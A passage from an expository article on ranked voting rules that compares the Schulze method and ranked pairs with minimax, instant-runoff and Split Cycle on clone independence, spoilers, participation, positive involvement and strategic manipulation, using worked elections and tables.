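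Ranked pairs is fast enough for most uses once the tie-break is fixed. According to CIVS, it is noticeably slower only with more than about twenty candidates. In Schulze's own timings, a million elections with 100 candidates took 47 seconds with his method and 760 seconds with ranked pairs, so both took less than a thousandth of a second per election. The difference may matter more for very large data sets. *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (2025) shows that ranked pairs with a fixed tie-break is P-complete, which suggests that using many processors would not speed it up much.

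Parkes and Xia (2012), in *A Complexity-of-Strategic-Behavior Comparison Between Schulze's Rule and Ranked Pairs*, recommend considering ranked pairs for practical use because working out how to manipulate it is NP-hard, unlike manipulating the Schulze method. This gives little protection when there are few candidates, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case as the number of candidates grows. With four candidates, a voter has only 24 strict rankings to try.

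### How often the methods agree

The two methods always agree when there is a Condorcet winner. They also agree when the Smith set is a cycle of three with unequal margins. In that case ranked pairs locks the two stronger victories and skips the weakest, so the candidate with the narrowest defeat wins. Both methods therefore elect Hutchinson in the Oakland school board race. They can disagree only if the Smith set has at least four candidates or some margins are equal.

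Schulze reports results from random elections that Wright simulated in 2009. With three candidates, the Schulze method, ranked pairs and minimax always agreed. With four candidates, the Schulze method agreed with minimax in 99.7 per cent of elections and with ranked pairs in 98.5 per cent. With seven candidates, the figures were 98.9 and 90.0 per cent.

Schulze ran a harsher test. He generated a million cases for each number of candidates, made sure that every candidate was in the Smith set, so that there was never a Condorcet winner, and put the strengths of the victories in random order. This is how often each pair of methods chose the same winner:

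| Candidates | Schulze and minimax | Schulze and ranked pairs | Ranked pairs and minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.0% | 86.6% | 81.6% |
| 7 | 91.9% | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| 10 | 92.3% | 58.2% | 52.9% |
| 20 | 95.6% | 37.1% | 35.3% |
| 50 | 98.4% | 19.8% | 19.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 12.2% | 12.1% |
| 200 | 99.6% | 7.3% | 7.3% |

The Schulze method and minimax agree least often with eight candidates, when they still pick the same winner in 91.8 per cent of cases. As the number of candidates grows further, they come to agree almost always, while ranked pairs agrees with both less often. Schulze argues that this similarity to minimax shows his winners are desirable. That argument persuades only people who already accept the minimax standard, which allows the Condorcet loser to win.

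These percentages are a poor guide to how often the methods would disagree in real elections. The design puts the strengths of the contests in random order, whereas in real elections a popular candidate tends to win many contests by large margins. More importantly, it leaves out elections with a Condorcet winner, which made up more than 99 per cent of the public elections that Todd and Volić counted.

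Agreement rates also do not show which winner is better when the methods disagree. Darlington's *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) tries to measure this. In each trial, 75 voters produced no Condorcet winner, and Darlington moved the voters, up to five times, until one appeared. The Schulze method had already picked that candidate in 67,965 of 100,000 trials, had picked someone else in 21,878 and had left a tie in 10,157. The Schulze method came second to minimax. The two disagreed in 12,354 trials, and where one of them had picked the eventual Condorcet winner, it was minimax 77 per cent of the time.

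The test suits minimax, which elects the candidate who needs the fewest extra votes to become the Condorcet winner. It is reasonable if you see a cycle as a near miss, where a slightly different electorate would have produced a clear winner. It is less informative if you see a cycle as a real conflict between majorities, and in that case it doesn't weaken the argument for ranked pairs as the method that keeps the largest compatible majorities.

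## How do the two methods respond to clones, added support and dropped candidates?

In 1934, Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost Oregon's Republican primary for governor to Joe Dunne and then stood as an independent. Together they took 182,442 votes, but the Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2022) opens with this case of similar candidates splitting the vote. Ranked ballots alone do not prevent such splitting, as the minimax result in the fifteen-voter election showed.

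### Clones

A rule is independent of clones if removing one member of a clone set never changes which outsiders win or whether at least one clone wins. Both the Schulze method and ranked pairs have this property because every voter ranks all the clones on the same side of any outsider x, so x has the same margin against each of them.

If a Schulze path between two candidates outside a clone set runs through several clones, the section from the first clone to the last can be replaced by a single clone. The links into and out of the clone set are as strong as before, and the path has fewer links, so it cannot be weaker. One clone therefore connects outsiders as well as five do. A path from an outsider x that reaches one clone could also have gone to any other clone at the same step, so the strongest paths from x to the clones are all equally strong, as are the strongest paths from the clones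 to x. This means that x disqualifies either every clone or none, however many there are. If no outsider disqualifies the clones, at least one of them wins, because disqualification cannot form a cycle among them.

In ranked pairs, x's victories over the clones have equal margins, so you reach them on the list together. If you skip one, a chain of locked victories must lead from that clone back to x. The chain leaves the clone set through some clone's victory over an outsider. The other clones beat that outsider by the same margin, and you have already locked those victories too. So every clone has a chain back to x, and you skip all of x's victories over them. Since you lock either all of these victories or none, the clones finish next to each other, in a block whose place does not depend on its size.

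The argument for ranked pairs assumes that no other margins are equal. When some are, the property depends on breaking ties with one voter's ballot, which, as Holliday and Pacuit point out, no longer treats all voters equally. For strict rankings, they report Tideman's suggestion of electing every candidate who wins when some voter's ballot breaks the ties.

### Raising the winner and reversing the ballots

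A rule is monotonic if moving the winner up on some ballots, without changing the order of the other candidates, never makes the winner lose. Suppose a wins under the Schulze method and some voters then raise a. Links out of a can only get stronger, links into a can only get weaker, and the other links stay the same. A path that starts at a never comes back to a, so it cannot get weaker. A path that ends at a touches a only in its last link, so it cannot get stronger. No other candidate can therefore disqualify a, and a still wins.

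For ranked pairs, the quickest proof that added support cannot make a winner lose uses Zavist and Tideman's test. An order passes if, for every majority it overrules, a chain of steps down the order has margins at least as large. Suppose an order with a on top passes, and some voters then raise a on their ballots. Chains that start lower down do not contain a, so they are unchanged. In a chain that starts at a, the first margin can only grow, and the margin the chain must match can only shrink. The same order still passes, so a still wins.

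Instant-runoff voting is not monotonic. Monotonicity covers only existing voters who change their ballots. Under both the Schulze method and ranked pairs, adding voters who rank the winner first can make that candidate lose.

Reversal symmetry requires that a sole winner not win when every ballot is reversed. Reversing the ballots reverses every link but keeps its strength. Under the Schulze method, each path from a to b becomes an equally strong path from b to a. A sole winner disqualifies everyone else, so after the reversal everyone else disqualifies that candidate. Ranked pairs goes through the same list with winners and losers swapped, makes the same decisions, and ends with the opposite order.

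Minimax fails in the fifteen-voter election, and IRV can fail with only five voters:

| Voters | Ballot | Reversed ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | a > b > c | c > b > a |
| 2 | b > c > a | a > c > b |
| 1 | c > a > b | b > a > c |

On the original ballots, IRV eliminates c, and a beats b by 3 to 2. On the reversed ballots, it eliminates b, and a beats c by 3 to 2.

### Candidates outside the Smith set

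Both methods also keep the same winner when a candidate outside the Smith set is removed. Under the Schulze method, every member of the set disqualifies every outsider, for the same reason that a Condorcet winner disqualifies everyone else. Paths through outsiders do not help members against each other either. Any member x can reach every other member inside the set without using a losing link, because otherwise the members x could not reach would beat everyone else and form a smaller Smith set. A path through an outsider has to return to the set by a losing link, so it is always weaker.

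Ranked pairs skips a victory only when a chain of victories leads the other way. No candidate outside the Smith set beats one inside it, so a chain between two members never passes through an outsider. Removing the outsiders therefore doesn't change which victories within the set are kept.

This prevents many weak candidates from changing the result by entering late or withdrawing, which neither minimax nor IRV does. In the fifteen-voter election, the minimax winner a is outside the Smith set, so removing a changes the result. In the 100-voter election, IRV elects a, although the Smith set contains only the Condorcet winner, b. If c withdraws, b wins.

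### Dropping the candidate who finishes last

The two methods differ when every candidate is in the Smith set. Local independence requires that removing the candidate who finishes first or last in a complete ranking leaves the order of the others unchanged.

The Schulze method ranks the candidates in the 21-voter election d, a, c, b. If b, who finished last, withdraws after the count, the remaining victories are a over c by 7, c over d by 3 and d over a by 1. The strongest path from a to d now has strength 3 and the path back has strength 1, so a disqualifies d. The new order is a, c, d, which moves d from first to last. Candidate d had been winning because of its paths to a and c, which both went through b. Ranked pairs gives the order a, c, d, b when b is included. Without b, it locks a over c and c over d, so the other three stay in the same order.

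Ranked pairs always behaves this way when the margins are all different. In Zavist and Tideman's test, the chain from x down to y contains only candidates ranked between them, so removing the top or bottom candidate breaks no chain between the others, and the rest of the order still passes.

Minimax fails on the same election. Ranking the candidates by their worst defeats gives d, a, c, b, but removing b changes the order to a, d, c. If you rank candidates by when IRV eliminates them, removing the last-placed candidate never changes the order of the others, since IRV would have eliminated that candidate first. Removing the winner can change it, as in the 100-voter election, where the IRV order is a, c, b, but b beats c without a.

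How serious this is depends on what the vote is for. If a committee is ranking projects and the last one turns out to be ineligible, it would be awkward to reorder the rest. The fault is hard to dismiss even when the vote fills a single office, because here the withdrawal also changes the winner. A defender of the Schulze method can reply that b is relevant, since b beats a.

### Making clone independence obvious

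Independence of clones does little good if candidates do not believe in it. Berker and colleagues argue that a candidate might still withdraw to avoid splitting the vote, or to avoid blame from supporters who think the vote was split, so they look for rules under which the property is easy to see. The idea comes from the economist Shengwu Li's work on auctions. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, you should bid what the item is worth to you, but seeing why takes some reasoning about other bids. In an auction where the price rises until one bidder is left, it is easy to see that you should stay in until the price passes that amount.

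A rule is obviously independent of clones if you can run it as a series of eliminations that meets four conditions:

1. As long as some clone survives, deleting the eliminated clones from the list of eliminations gives a list that would also have appeared if only one clone had stood. Once all the clones are out, the same holds if you keep only the last of them.
2. An observer who sees all the working so far, but can do only a small fixed amount of calculation, can never be sure that a particular surviving candidate will lose.
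3. The procedure treats all candidates alike.
4. The last survivor is the candidate whom the rule elects.

Without the second condition, every rule that is independent of clones would pass, because you could compute the full ranking first and then eliminate candidates from the bottom up.

IRV qualifies with its usual eliminations. When it eliminates a clone, its ballots pass to the next surviving clone, so the group keeps its votes. For ranked pairs, you eliminate a candidate the first time you lock a victory over them. In the 21-voter election, you eliminate b when you lock d over b, c when you lock a over c, and d when you lock c over d, which leaves a.

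The Schulze method has no such rounds. You still have to compare the path strengths after finding them, and as soon as you see that P[a,b] is larger than P[b,a], you know that b will lose. If the procedure brings in two new candidates between one elimination and the next, the observer learns of two losers and can name the one who is still on the ballot. The procedure therefore has to bring in candidates one at a time, in an order derived from the pairwise matrix. Berker and colleagues then construct elections with "pseudo-clones", candidates who are not clones but, like clones, have identical pairwise results against everyone else. By cloning one pseudo-clone at a time, they get a family of elections in which no procedure can satisfy the first condition every time.

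This theorem is about procedures and does not measure what voters understand. The proofs of ordinary clone independence given above are about equally long for the two methods. The practical benefit is clearer. If a clone withdraws during an IRV or ranked pairs count, officials can continue without starting again.

### Spoilers

A more basic limit of independence of clones is that real candidates are almost never exact clones. In Florida's 2000 presidential election, George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 537 votes while Ralph Nader took 97,488, many of which would probably have gone to Gore if Nader had not run. Had Florida used ranked ballots, Gore and Nader would not have been clones if even one voter had ranked Bush between them.

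Holliday and Pacuit therefore define a spoiler without mentioning similarity. Candidate b spoils the election for a if a would win without b, more voters prefer a to b than b to a, and neither of them wins when b stands. A rule under which this never happens is immune to spoilers. The definition includes the majority condition because b's presence is a fair reason for a to lose if most voters prefer b to a. This is the case in the 21-voter election, so b is not a spoiler there, even though a would win under the Schulze method if b withdrew. In the Alaska election, Palin was a spoiler under IRV, because Begich, the Condorcet winner, would have won without her.

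The Schulze method and ranked pairs are not immune either. Holliday and Pacuit prove this with one five-candidate election for each. The right-hand column below is their example for ranked pairs, and the middle one has the same structure as their example for the Schulze method:

| Margin | Schulze example | Ranked pairs example |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | a over b | a over b |
| 18 | a over d | a over e |
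| 16 | d over e | b over e |
| 14 | c over b | c over b |
| 12 | b over e | e over c |
| 10 | e over a | c over d |
| 8 | a over c | d over a |
| 6 | d over c | a over c |
| 4 | e over c | e over d |
| 2 | d over b | d over b |

In the Schulze example without b, c loses to everyone, and a wins the cycle of a, d and e because a has the narrowest defeat. When b stands, c beats b, which creates a path of strength 10 from c through b and e to a. The path continues from a to d, so c has a path of strength at least 10 to every other candidate, while no path to c is stronger than 8. Adding b, whom a beats by 20, therefore changes the Schulze winner from a to c, even though c still loses to a, d and e.

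In the ranked pairs example without b, you lock a over e, e over c and c over d, then skip d over a, and a wins. With b in the race, you lock c over b and b over e before you reach e over c, so you skip it. That breaks the chain from a to d, so you lock d over a, then skip a over c, and c wins. Each method elects a in the other's example, so neither is clearly safer.

### Split Cycle

Holliday and Pacuit's own method, Split Cycle, is immune to spoilers. It finds the narrowest victory in every majority cycle and discards all of these victories. The remaining victories count as defeats, and every undefeated candidate wins. At least one candidate is always undefeated, because the method would have discarded the narrowest defeat in any cycle. In terms of paths, x defeats y only if x beats y directly by a margin larger than the strength of the strongest path from y back to x.

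Immunity follows quickly. Suppose a wins without b, and a beats b. When b enters, it cannot defeat a, because a defeat requires a direct victory. The other candidates' margins over a stay the same, and b can only add paths from a back to them. None of them defeated a before, so none does now, and a still wins.

The drawback of Split Cycle is that it produces more ties. In the 21-voter election, it discards the victories of b over a, c over d and d over a, which leaves a, the ranked pairs winner, and d, the Schulze winner, undefeated. Every winner under either of those methods is also a Split Cycle winner, so you can see both as tie-breakers for Split Cycle. In each of the five-candidate elections above, Split Cycle elects both a and c.

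Some of these ties are unavoidable under a requirement that Holliday and Pacuit call stability for winners. It says that a candidate who would win without some rival, and who beats that rival, must stay a winner when the rival runs. In Aazami and Bray's election, where ranked pairs elects A and the Schulze method elects B, all six margins are different. A wins the remaining cycle without B and beats B by 1, and B wins the remaining cycle without C and beats C by 5, so the requirement makes both A and B winners. Holliday and Pacuit cite a theorem that no rule that treats voters alike and candidates alike can meet this requirement and also always elect a single winner when all margins differ.

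The Schulze method breaks the requirement here by electing B. Holliday and Pacuit say that B steals the election from A in such a case, because B enters and wins even though A beats B. This gives A's supporters an objection that doesn't depend on the size of the defeats, although A's majority over B is only one vote. Ranked pairs never allows stealing when all margins differ. Minimax is immune to spoilers but not to stealing. In the fifteen-voter election, b, c and d tie when a does not stand, but a wins after entering, despite losing to all three head to head.

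Ties under Split Cycle are rare with few candidates. These are Holliday and Pacuit's estimates of the average number of winners in very large elections with random ballots:

| Candidates | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of winners | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.42 | 1.62 |

With seven candidates and up to a few thousand voters, Split Cycle leaves several winners in only about one per cent more elections than the Schulze method does. In the worst case, though, Split Cycle can choose all but two of the candidates as winners even when every margin is different, and one extra ballot is not always enough to leave a single winner.

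With four candidates and random ballots, the Schulze method and Split Cycle give different results in about one large election in a hundred, which limits the case against the Schulze method. Holliday and Pacuit simulated four-candidate elections and looked at those in which the two methods differed. In 89 to 100 per cent of them, depending on the setup, the Schulze method had rejected a candidate who would have won if a rival whom they beat or tied with had not run. Holliday and Pacuit argue that only disagreements matter when you choose between two rules, just as two insurance policies differ only in what they pay after an accident. That is a fair way to decide which rule is better, but it doesn't show that the choice matters much.

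An organisation with one post to fill also has to break Split Cycle's ties, and whichever of A and B it picks, the other can still make the same complaint. Holliday and Pacuit accept this but reply that a rule should at least distinguish a clear winner from a candidate who needed a tie-break.

You can get immunity to spoilers without these ties by giving up independence of clones. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (Holliday, 2025) studies a rule for general elections with four candidates, the format Alaska uses. The rule elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins and breaks ties in favour of the smallest loss. It is immune to spoilers and much easier to explain than paths or locked victories, but counting wins makes it sensitive to clones. Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, and x wins because it has the narrowest defeat. If a clone of z enters, y gains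 a second win while x still has only one, so x loses.

### The axioms side by side

Whether ranked pairs satisfies independence of clones depends on how you treat equal margins, and whether IRV does depends on how you treat ties for the fewest first places. Split Cycle does not rank all the candidates, so local independence does not apply to it, and Berker and colleagues did not analyse it.

| Axiom | Schulze | Ranked pairs | Split Cycle | Minimax | IRV |
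|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of clones | yes | yes, with the right tie-break | yes | no | yes, with the right tie-break |
| Monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Reversal symmetry | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Independence of candidates outside the Smith set | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Local independence | no | yes | does not apply | no | for last place only |
| Obvious independence of clones | no | yes | not analysed | no | yes |
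| Immunity to spoilers | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Immunity to stealing | no | if all margins differ | yes | no | no |

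## What do both methods fail, and could any Condorcet extension avoid it?

Under both the Schulze method and ranked pairs, the winner still wins if voters move that candidate up on existing ballots. But the winner can lose if additional people vote and rank that candidate first. Part of this problem affects every Condorcet extension, and the rest results from properties that these two methods have and others lack.

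### Turning out can hurt

A rule satisfies participation if voting never gives a voter a worse result, by that voter's own ranking, than staying home. In 1983 Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams showed that IRV violates participation and named the effect the no-show paradox. In 1988 Hervé Moulin proved that every Condorcet extension that names a single winner also violates it when there are at least four candidates and 25 voters.

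Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, showed that every Condorcet extension suffers from the no-show paradox when there are at least four candidates and at least 12 voters. With four candidates and up to 11 voters, some Condorcet extension avoids it. They wrote the question as a logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a formula true. For up to 11 voters, the solver found a rule in the form of a table that assigns a winner to each of 1,204,215 possible sets of margins. The rule picks a minimax winner in 99.8 per cent of them and, unlike minimax, always elects a member of the Smith set.

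For 12 voters the solver proved that no such rule exists, and the proof is short enough to check by hand. It starts with ten voters:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 2 | a > b > d > c |
| 3 | b > d > c > a |
| 3 | c > a > b > d |
| 2 | d > c > a > b |

These ballots stay the same if a swaps names with d and b swaps names with c. We can therefore assume that a or b wins, since the argument for c or d is the same with the names swapped. Suppose the rule satisfies participation.

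1. Add two voters with a > b > c > d. They must not end up worse off, so the winner is still a or b.
2. Suppose it is a. Remove two of the b > d > c > a voters. They rank a last, so a must still win, or voting would have hurt them. Add one a > c > d > b voter, and a must win again. But c now beats every rival by one vote, which is a contradiction.
3. So b wins after step 1. Remove the d > c > a > b voter's ballot once, and b still wins, because that voter ranks b last. Remove two c > a > b > d voters, who prefer everyone except d to b, and the winner is b or d.
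4. If it is b, add two b > a > d > c voters. Candidate b must still win, but a is now the Condorcet winner.
5. If it is d, remove one a > b > c > d voter and add three d > c > b > a voters. Candidate d must still win, but b is now the Condorcet winner.

None of these elections has more than 12 voters. Allowing ties for first place only raises the number of voters at which the paradox becomes unavoidable, to 17 if voters judge a tie by the best candidate in it and to 14 if they judge it by the worst.

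With three candidates, both methods satisfy participation if a fixed order breaks any ties. Moulin showed this for minimax, and both methods pick the same winners as minimax when there are three candidates. Brandt reports a converse for three-candidate Condorcet extensions whose result doesn't change when every ballot is copied the same number of times. Any such extension that satisfies the version of participation in which voters judge a tie by its best member always chooses from the minimax winners.

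### How each method fails

Four candidates are enough for ranked pairs to fail. Suppose an election has the margins in the middle column below. (Whenever all the margins are odd, some set of ballots produces them.) Two more people then vote a > d > c > b.

| Victory | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 13 | 15 |
| c over b | 11 | 13 |
| b over d | 7 | 5 |
| d over c | 5 | 7 |
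| d over a | 3 | 1 |
| a over c | 1 | 3 |

Before the two new voters cast their ballots, ranked pairs locks a over b, c over b and b over d. This puts a above d, so the method skips d's victory over a, and a wins. After they vote, d over c moves ahead of b over d, so the method locks it. This puts d above b through c, so the method skips b over d. Nothing now places a above d, so the method locks d's victory over a, although its margin is only 1, and d wins. By voting, the two new voters changed the winner from their first choice to their second. Two more identical ballots would make a the Condorcet winner, and a would win again. The Schulze method elects a with none, two or four of these ballots.

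Schulze gives an example against his own method, with 19 voters and six candidates, in which a wins. Two more voters then arrive with the ballot a > e > f > c > b > d, and the winner becomes d, their last choice. Six of the contests form a cycle, and these decide the result:

| Link | a→b | b→c | c→d | d→e | e→f | f→a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with 19 voters | 7 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
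| Margin with 21 voters | 9 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The path from a to d uses the first three links, and its strength falls from 3 to 1 because the new voters rank c above b. The path from d back to a uses the other three, and its strength rises from 1 to 3 because the new voters rank e above f.

If they had ranked only a, a would still have won. Such a ballot changes only the contests that involve a, and always in a's favour, so the argument that raising a winner does no harm also applies here. The same is true of ranked pairs. If the rules allow incomplete ballots, a voter whose favourite is winning therefore never has a reason to stay at home, but sometimes has a reason to leave their other preferences off the ballot.

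### Positive involvement

Participation may be too strong a requirement for a voting rule. A new voter who prefers x to y may rank other candidates above both, and one of those may be x's strongest rival but no threat to y. Holliday and Pacuit therefore reject participation as a requirement. In their example, two new voters who prefer b to d change the margins so that d has exactly the position b had before. If b won before they voted, any rule that treats candidates alike must elect d afterward.

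Positive involvement is a weaker requirement that avoids this objection. If x wins, adding a ballot that ranks x alone in first place must not make x lose. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method both fail it in the examples above. In its example, the Schulze method also fails the mirror-image axiom, negative involvement, which says that adding a ballot with a losing candidate in last place must not make that candidate win.

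Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting*, point out that violating positive involvement is a fault even if everyone votes, and votes sincerely, because more support for a candidate has made that candidate lose. IRV satisfies positive involvement, although it is not monotonic. Few Condorcet extensions satisfy it. In 2001 Joaquín Pérez found that minimax was the only one he knew of that did. Split Cycle also does.

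The Schulze method can drop a winner because of a new ballot that ranks that candidate first, but only if it then disagrees with Split Cycle. This is because every Schulze winner is also a Split Cycle winner, and Split Cycle never drops a winner in this way. With four candidates, the two methods rarely disagree. Holliday and Pacuit found in simulations that failures become more common as candidates are added and rarer as voters are added, because a single ballot then seldom changes anything. They also compared the risk that a ballot hurts its own favourite with the risk that it hurts any winner. Some methods did strikingly badly by this measure, such as Copeland's method, which counts head-to-head wins, but the Schulze method was not among them.

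### The defensible set

Holliday (2024), in *The defensible set and a new impossibility theorem in voting*, showed that a Condorcet extension satisfying positive involvement can elect only candidates in the defensible set. A candidate x belongs to this set if, for every y who beats x, some z beats y by at least as much as y beats x. If y's supporters demand that y replace x, the same reasoning would then remove y in favor of z.

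In the 21-voter election, a and d are defensible. Candidate c is not, because a beats c by 7 and no candidate beats a by more than 5. Suppose a rule elects c, and six voters who rank c > a > b > d then join the election. Positive involvement requires c to still win. But a now beats c by 1, b by 1 and d by 5, so a is the Condorcet winner and a Condorcet extension must elect a instead.

The general proof is the same. Suppose a Condorcet extension that satisfies positive involvement elects x, but x is not defensible, so some y beats x by more than anyone beats y. Let k be the largest margin against y. If k is negative, y is already the Condorcet winner, so the rule could not have elected x. Otherwise, add k + 1 ballots with x first and y second. Now y beats every candidate other than x by at least 1. With strict rankings, the margins are either all odd or all even, so y's margin over x was at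 least k + 2 and is still at least 1. The rule must elect y, but positive involvement requires x to keep winning. So on strict rankings, every Condorcet extension that satisfies positive involvement elects only defensible candidates.

A method can elect only defensible candidates and still fail positive involvement. Baldwin's rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score, elects only defensible candidates when there are three. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) gives an election with two ballots each of a > c > b, b > a > c and c > b > a, in which all three candidates tie under Baldwin's rule. Adding a seventh voter with c > a > b makes a the only winner, so c loses because of a voter who ranks it first. The Schulze method and ranked pairs elect only defensible candidates however many there are, but with more than three candidates they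 too can fail positive involvement.

### Why the two methods cannot be repaired

Holliday proved in 2024 that no Condorcet extension can keep the attractive properties of these two methods and also satisfy positive involvement if it depends, as they do, only on how the margins rank by size. He left open whether a rule that used more information could do so.

Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, closed that gap. No voting rule of any kind has all four of these properties:

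- It elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.
- It never elects a Condorcet loser.
- It satisfies positive involvement.
- It is resolvable, which means that one extra ballot can make any of the tied winners the sole winner.

The proof assumes that such a rule exists and follows it through five elections with the candidates a, b, c, d and e:

| Voters | Change from the previous election | Result |
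|---|---|---|
| 219 | none | Only a and d are defensible, and d is the Condorcet loser, so a wins. |
| 245 | add 26 ballots a > d > b > e > c | a still wins. |
| 238 | remove 7 ballots d > a > c > e > b | d cannot win, because d would then still win when these ballots returned. The only other defensible candidate is b, so b wins. |
| 261 | add 23 ballots b > d > e > a > c | b still wins. |
| 254 | remove 7 ballots d > b > a > c > e | d cannot win, for the same reason as before, but d is now the only defensible candidate. |

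If a or b only ties for first place at some step, then by resolvability, adding one ballot can break the tie. The margins are far enough apart that these extra ballots do not change who is defensible.

Ranked pairs and the Schulze method have the first, second and fourth properties, so they must fail positive involvement, and no adjustment that preserves those three can fix this. Allowing more ballots to break a tie doesn't help, since the theorem holds for any fixed number of ballots. A lottery doesn't help either. If a rule assigns chances of winning and meets both Condorcet conditions, adding a ballot with x on top can sometimes reduce x's chance from 100% to something lower, or from above zero to zero.

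Holliday also proved that independence of clones can replace the Condorcet loser condition in the theorem. This leaves few ways out:

| Rule | Condorcet winner | Never a Condorcet loser | Independence of clones | Resolvable | Positive involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulze | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ranked pairs | yes | yes | yes, with the right tie-break | yes | no |
| Minimax | yes | no | no | yes, if the extra ballot may contain ties | yes |
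| Split Cycle | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Borda count | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

Which fault matters most depends on the election. With three candidates the question hardly arises, because minimax has none of its usual faults, ties aside. With more candidates, a group that can accept an occasional tie gives up the least by using Split Cycle. A group that must always choose one winner has to break that tie, and the theorem limits how well any tie-break based only on the ballots can behave.

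### Later preferences can harm earlier ones

A rule satisfies later-no-harm if adding a lower choice to your ballot never makes a candidate you ranked higher lose. IRV has this property because it does not look at a lower choice until it has eliminated every candidate above it. The 100-voter election from the first section shows that our two methods do not. On the full ballots b is the Condorcet winner, and both methods elect b. Now suppose that the 45 voters with a > b > c rank only a:

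| Contest | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| a over c | 65–35 | 30 |
| c over b | 35–20 | 15 |
| b over a | 55–45 | 10 |

Measured by margins, a's defeat is the narrowest, so both methods elect a. If the 45 voters who rank a first add b as their second choice, b beats c by 65 to 35 and wins instead of a.

Every Condorcet extension fails later-no-harm, which requires that voters never hurt a candidate they have ranked by adding others below. Consider an election with nine voters. Two rank only a, two rank only b, two rank only c, and the other three vote a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. Then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 1. Suppose a wins, alone or tied. If the two voters who ranked only a add c in second place, c beats b by 1 and still beats a by 1, so c is the Condorcet winner and a loses. Replacing a with b, b with c and c with a leaves the original votes unchanged, so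 the same argument applies if b or c wins.

This is a drawback for voters, who can sometimes do better by ranking fewer candidates. It also follows directly from the purpose of Condorcet extensions. In the 100-voter election, b wins because a's supporters prefer b to c, and the rule can use that preference only by counting the rankings below their first choice.

### Burying and the difficulty of planning it

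Supporters of a can also bury b, which means ranking b below a candidate they like less. If all 45 vote a > c > b, then c beats b by 80 to 20, a beats c by 65 to 35, and b beats a by 55 to 45. Again a has the narrowest defeat and wins under both methods. Burying works if 21 of the 45 do it, while leaving b off the ballot takes at least 41 who rank only a.

Burying can also backfire. If the 20 supporters of b respond by burying a and voting b > c > a, then c beats a by 55 to 45 and b by 80 to 20. The Condorcet winner is now c, the sincere last choice of both groups.

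The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that with three or more candidates, under every reasonable rule that names a single winner, a voter can sometimes get a better result by casting a false ballot. Computer scientists have therefore asked whether such a ballot can at least be hard to find. Finding one is NP-hard for ranked pairs, even for a single voter who knows all the other ballots, but easy for the Schulze method.

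Parkes and Xia show why it is easy for one voter to work out how to manipulate the Schulze method. A single strict ranking shifts each margin by exactly 1, so it can make a candidate the sole winner only if that candidate already ties for first on the other ballots. In that case, the voter can construct the ballot using Schulze's proof that one ballot can break any tie. This weakness is less worrying than it sounds because ties for first become rare as the electorate grows.

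Blocking a candidate is also easy, even for a group. M additional voters can stop c from being the sole winner exactly when some rival x has P[x,c] ≥ P[c,x] − 2M, where P[x,c] is the strength of the strongest path from x to c. In the 21-voter election, the strongest path from the winner d to the runner-up a has strength 5, and the strongest path back has strength 3, so one more voter can stop d from being the sole winner.

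Parkes and Xia proved that ranked pairs also makes several kinds of interference NP-hard, such as adding or removing candidates or ballots and bribing voters. Each needs its own proof, because resistance to one does not imply resistance to another. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues, 2026) compares the 44 standard ways an organiser can interfere, under seven voting rules including Schulze and ranked pairs. It identifies 1,901 new cases in which one of two types of interference can succeed where the other fails, and 64 in which both always succeed or fail together.

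Hardness of this kind means only that some elections are hard to manipulate, so quick methods may still work in most of them. Parkes and Xia cite a result that, for a wide class of rules including both of these, would-be manipulators can usually tell from their number alone whether they will succeed. The 45 supporters of a need only a poll that shows b ahead and a rough idea of how the method resolves a cycle. The protection for b comes from the difficulty of getting 21 people to vote against their real preferences and from their fear of electing c, which are the same under both methods.

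## Do they respect majorities when every ballot is a strict ranking, and does instant runoff?

Strategy aside, voters expect a voting rule to follow the majority. With two candidates everyone agrees what that means. With more, it can mean several things, and five criteria cover most of them on strict rankings:

1. Majority winner: a candidate whom more than half of the voters rank first wins.
2. Mutual majority: if more than half of the voters rank every member of some group above everyone outside it, the winner comes from that group. Theorists call such voters a solid coalition.
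3. Condorcet loser: a candidate who loses to every other candidate never wins.
4. Condorcet winner: a candidate who beats every other candidate wins.
5. Smith: the winner comes from the Smith set.

The Smith criterion implies the other four. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the Smith set. If there is a Condorcet loser, every other candidate beats it, so it is not in the Smith set, which is the smallest group whose members all beat every outsider. And if more than half of the voters rank every member of some group above every outsider, each member beats each outsider, so the Smith set lies inside the group.

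The majority winner criterion is the weakest in the chain. It is the mutual majority criterion applied to a single candidate, and it also follows from the Condorcet winner criterion, because a candidate ranked first by more than half of the voters beats every other candidate head-to-head. The Condorcet loser criterion does not imply it. The Borda count satisfies the Condorcet loser criterion but can reject a majority's favourite. For example, if three voters rank a > b > c and two rank b > c > a, then b wins by 12 points to 11. The mutual majority criterion does not imply the Condorcet loser criterion, because a candidate can lose every head-to-head contest even when no majority agrees on a group to rank on top.

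| Rule | Majority winner | Mutual majority | Condorcet loser | Condorcet winner | Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most first places wins | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Borda count | no | no | yes | no | no |
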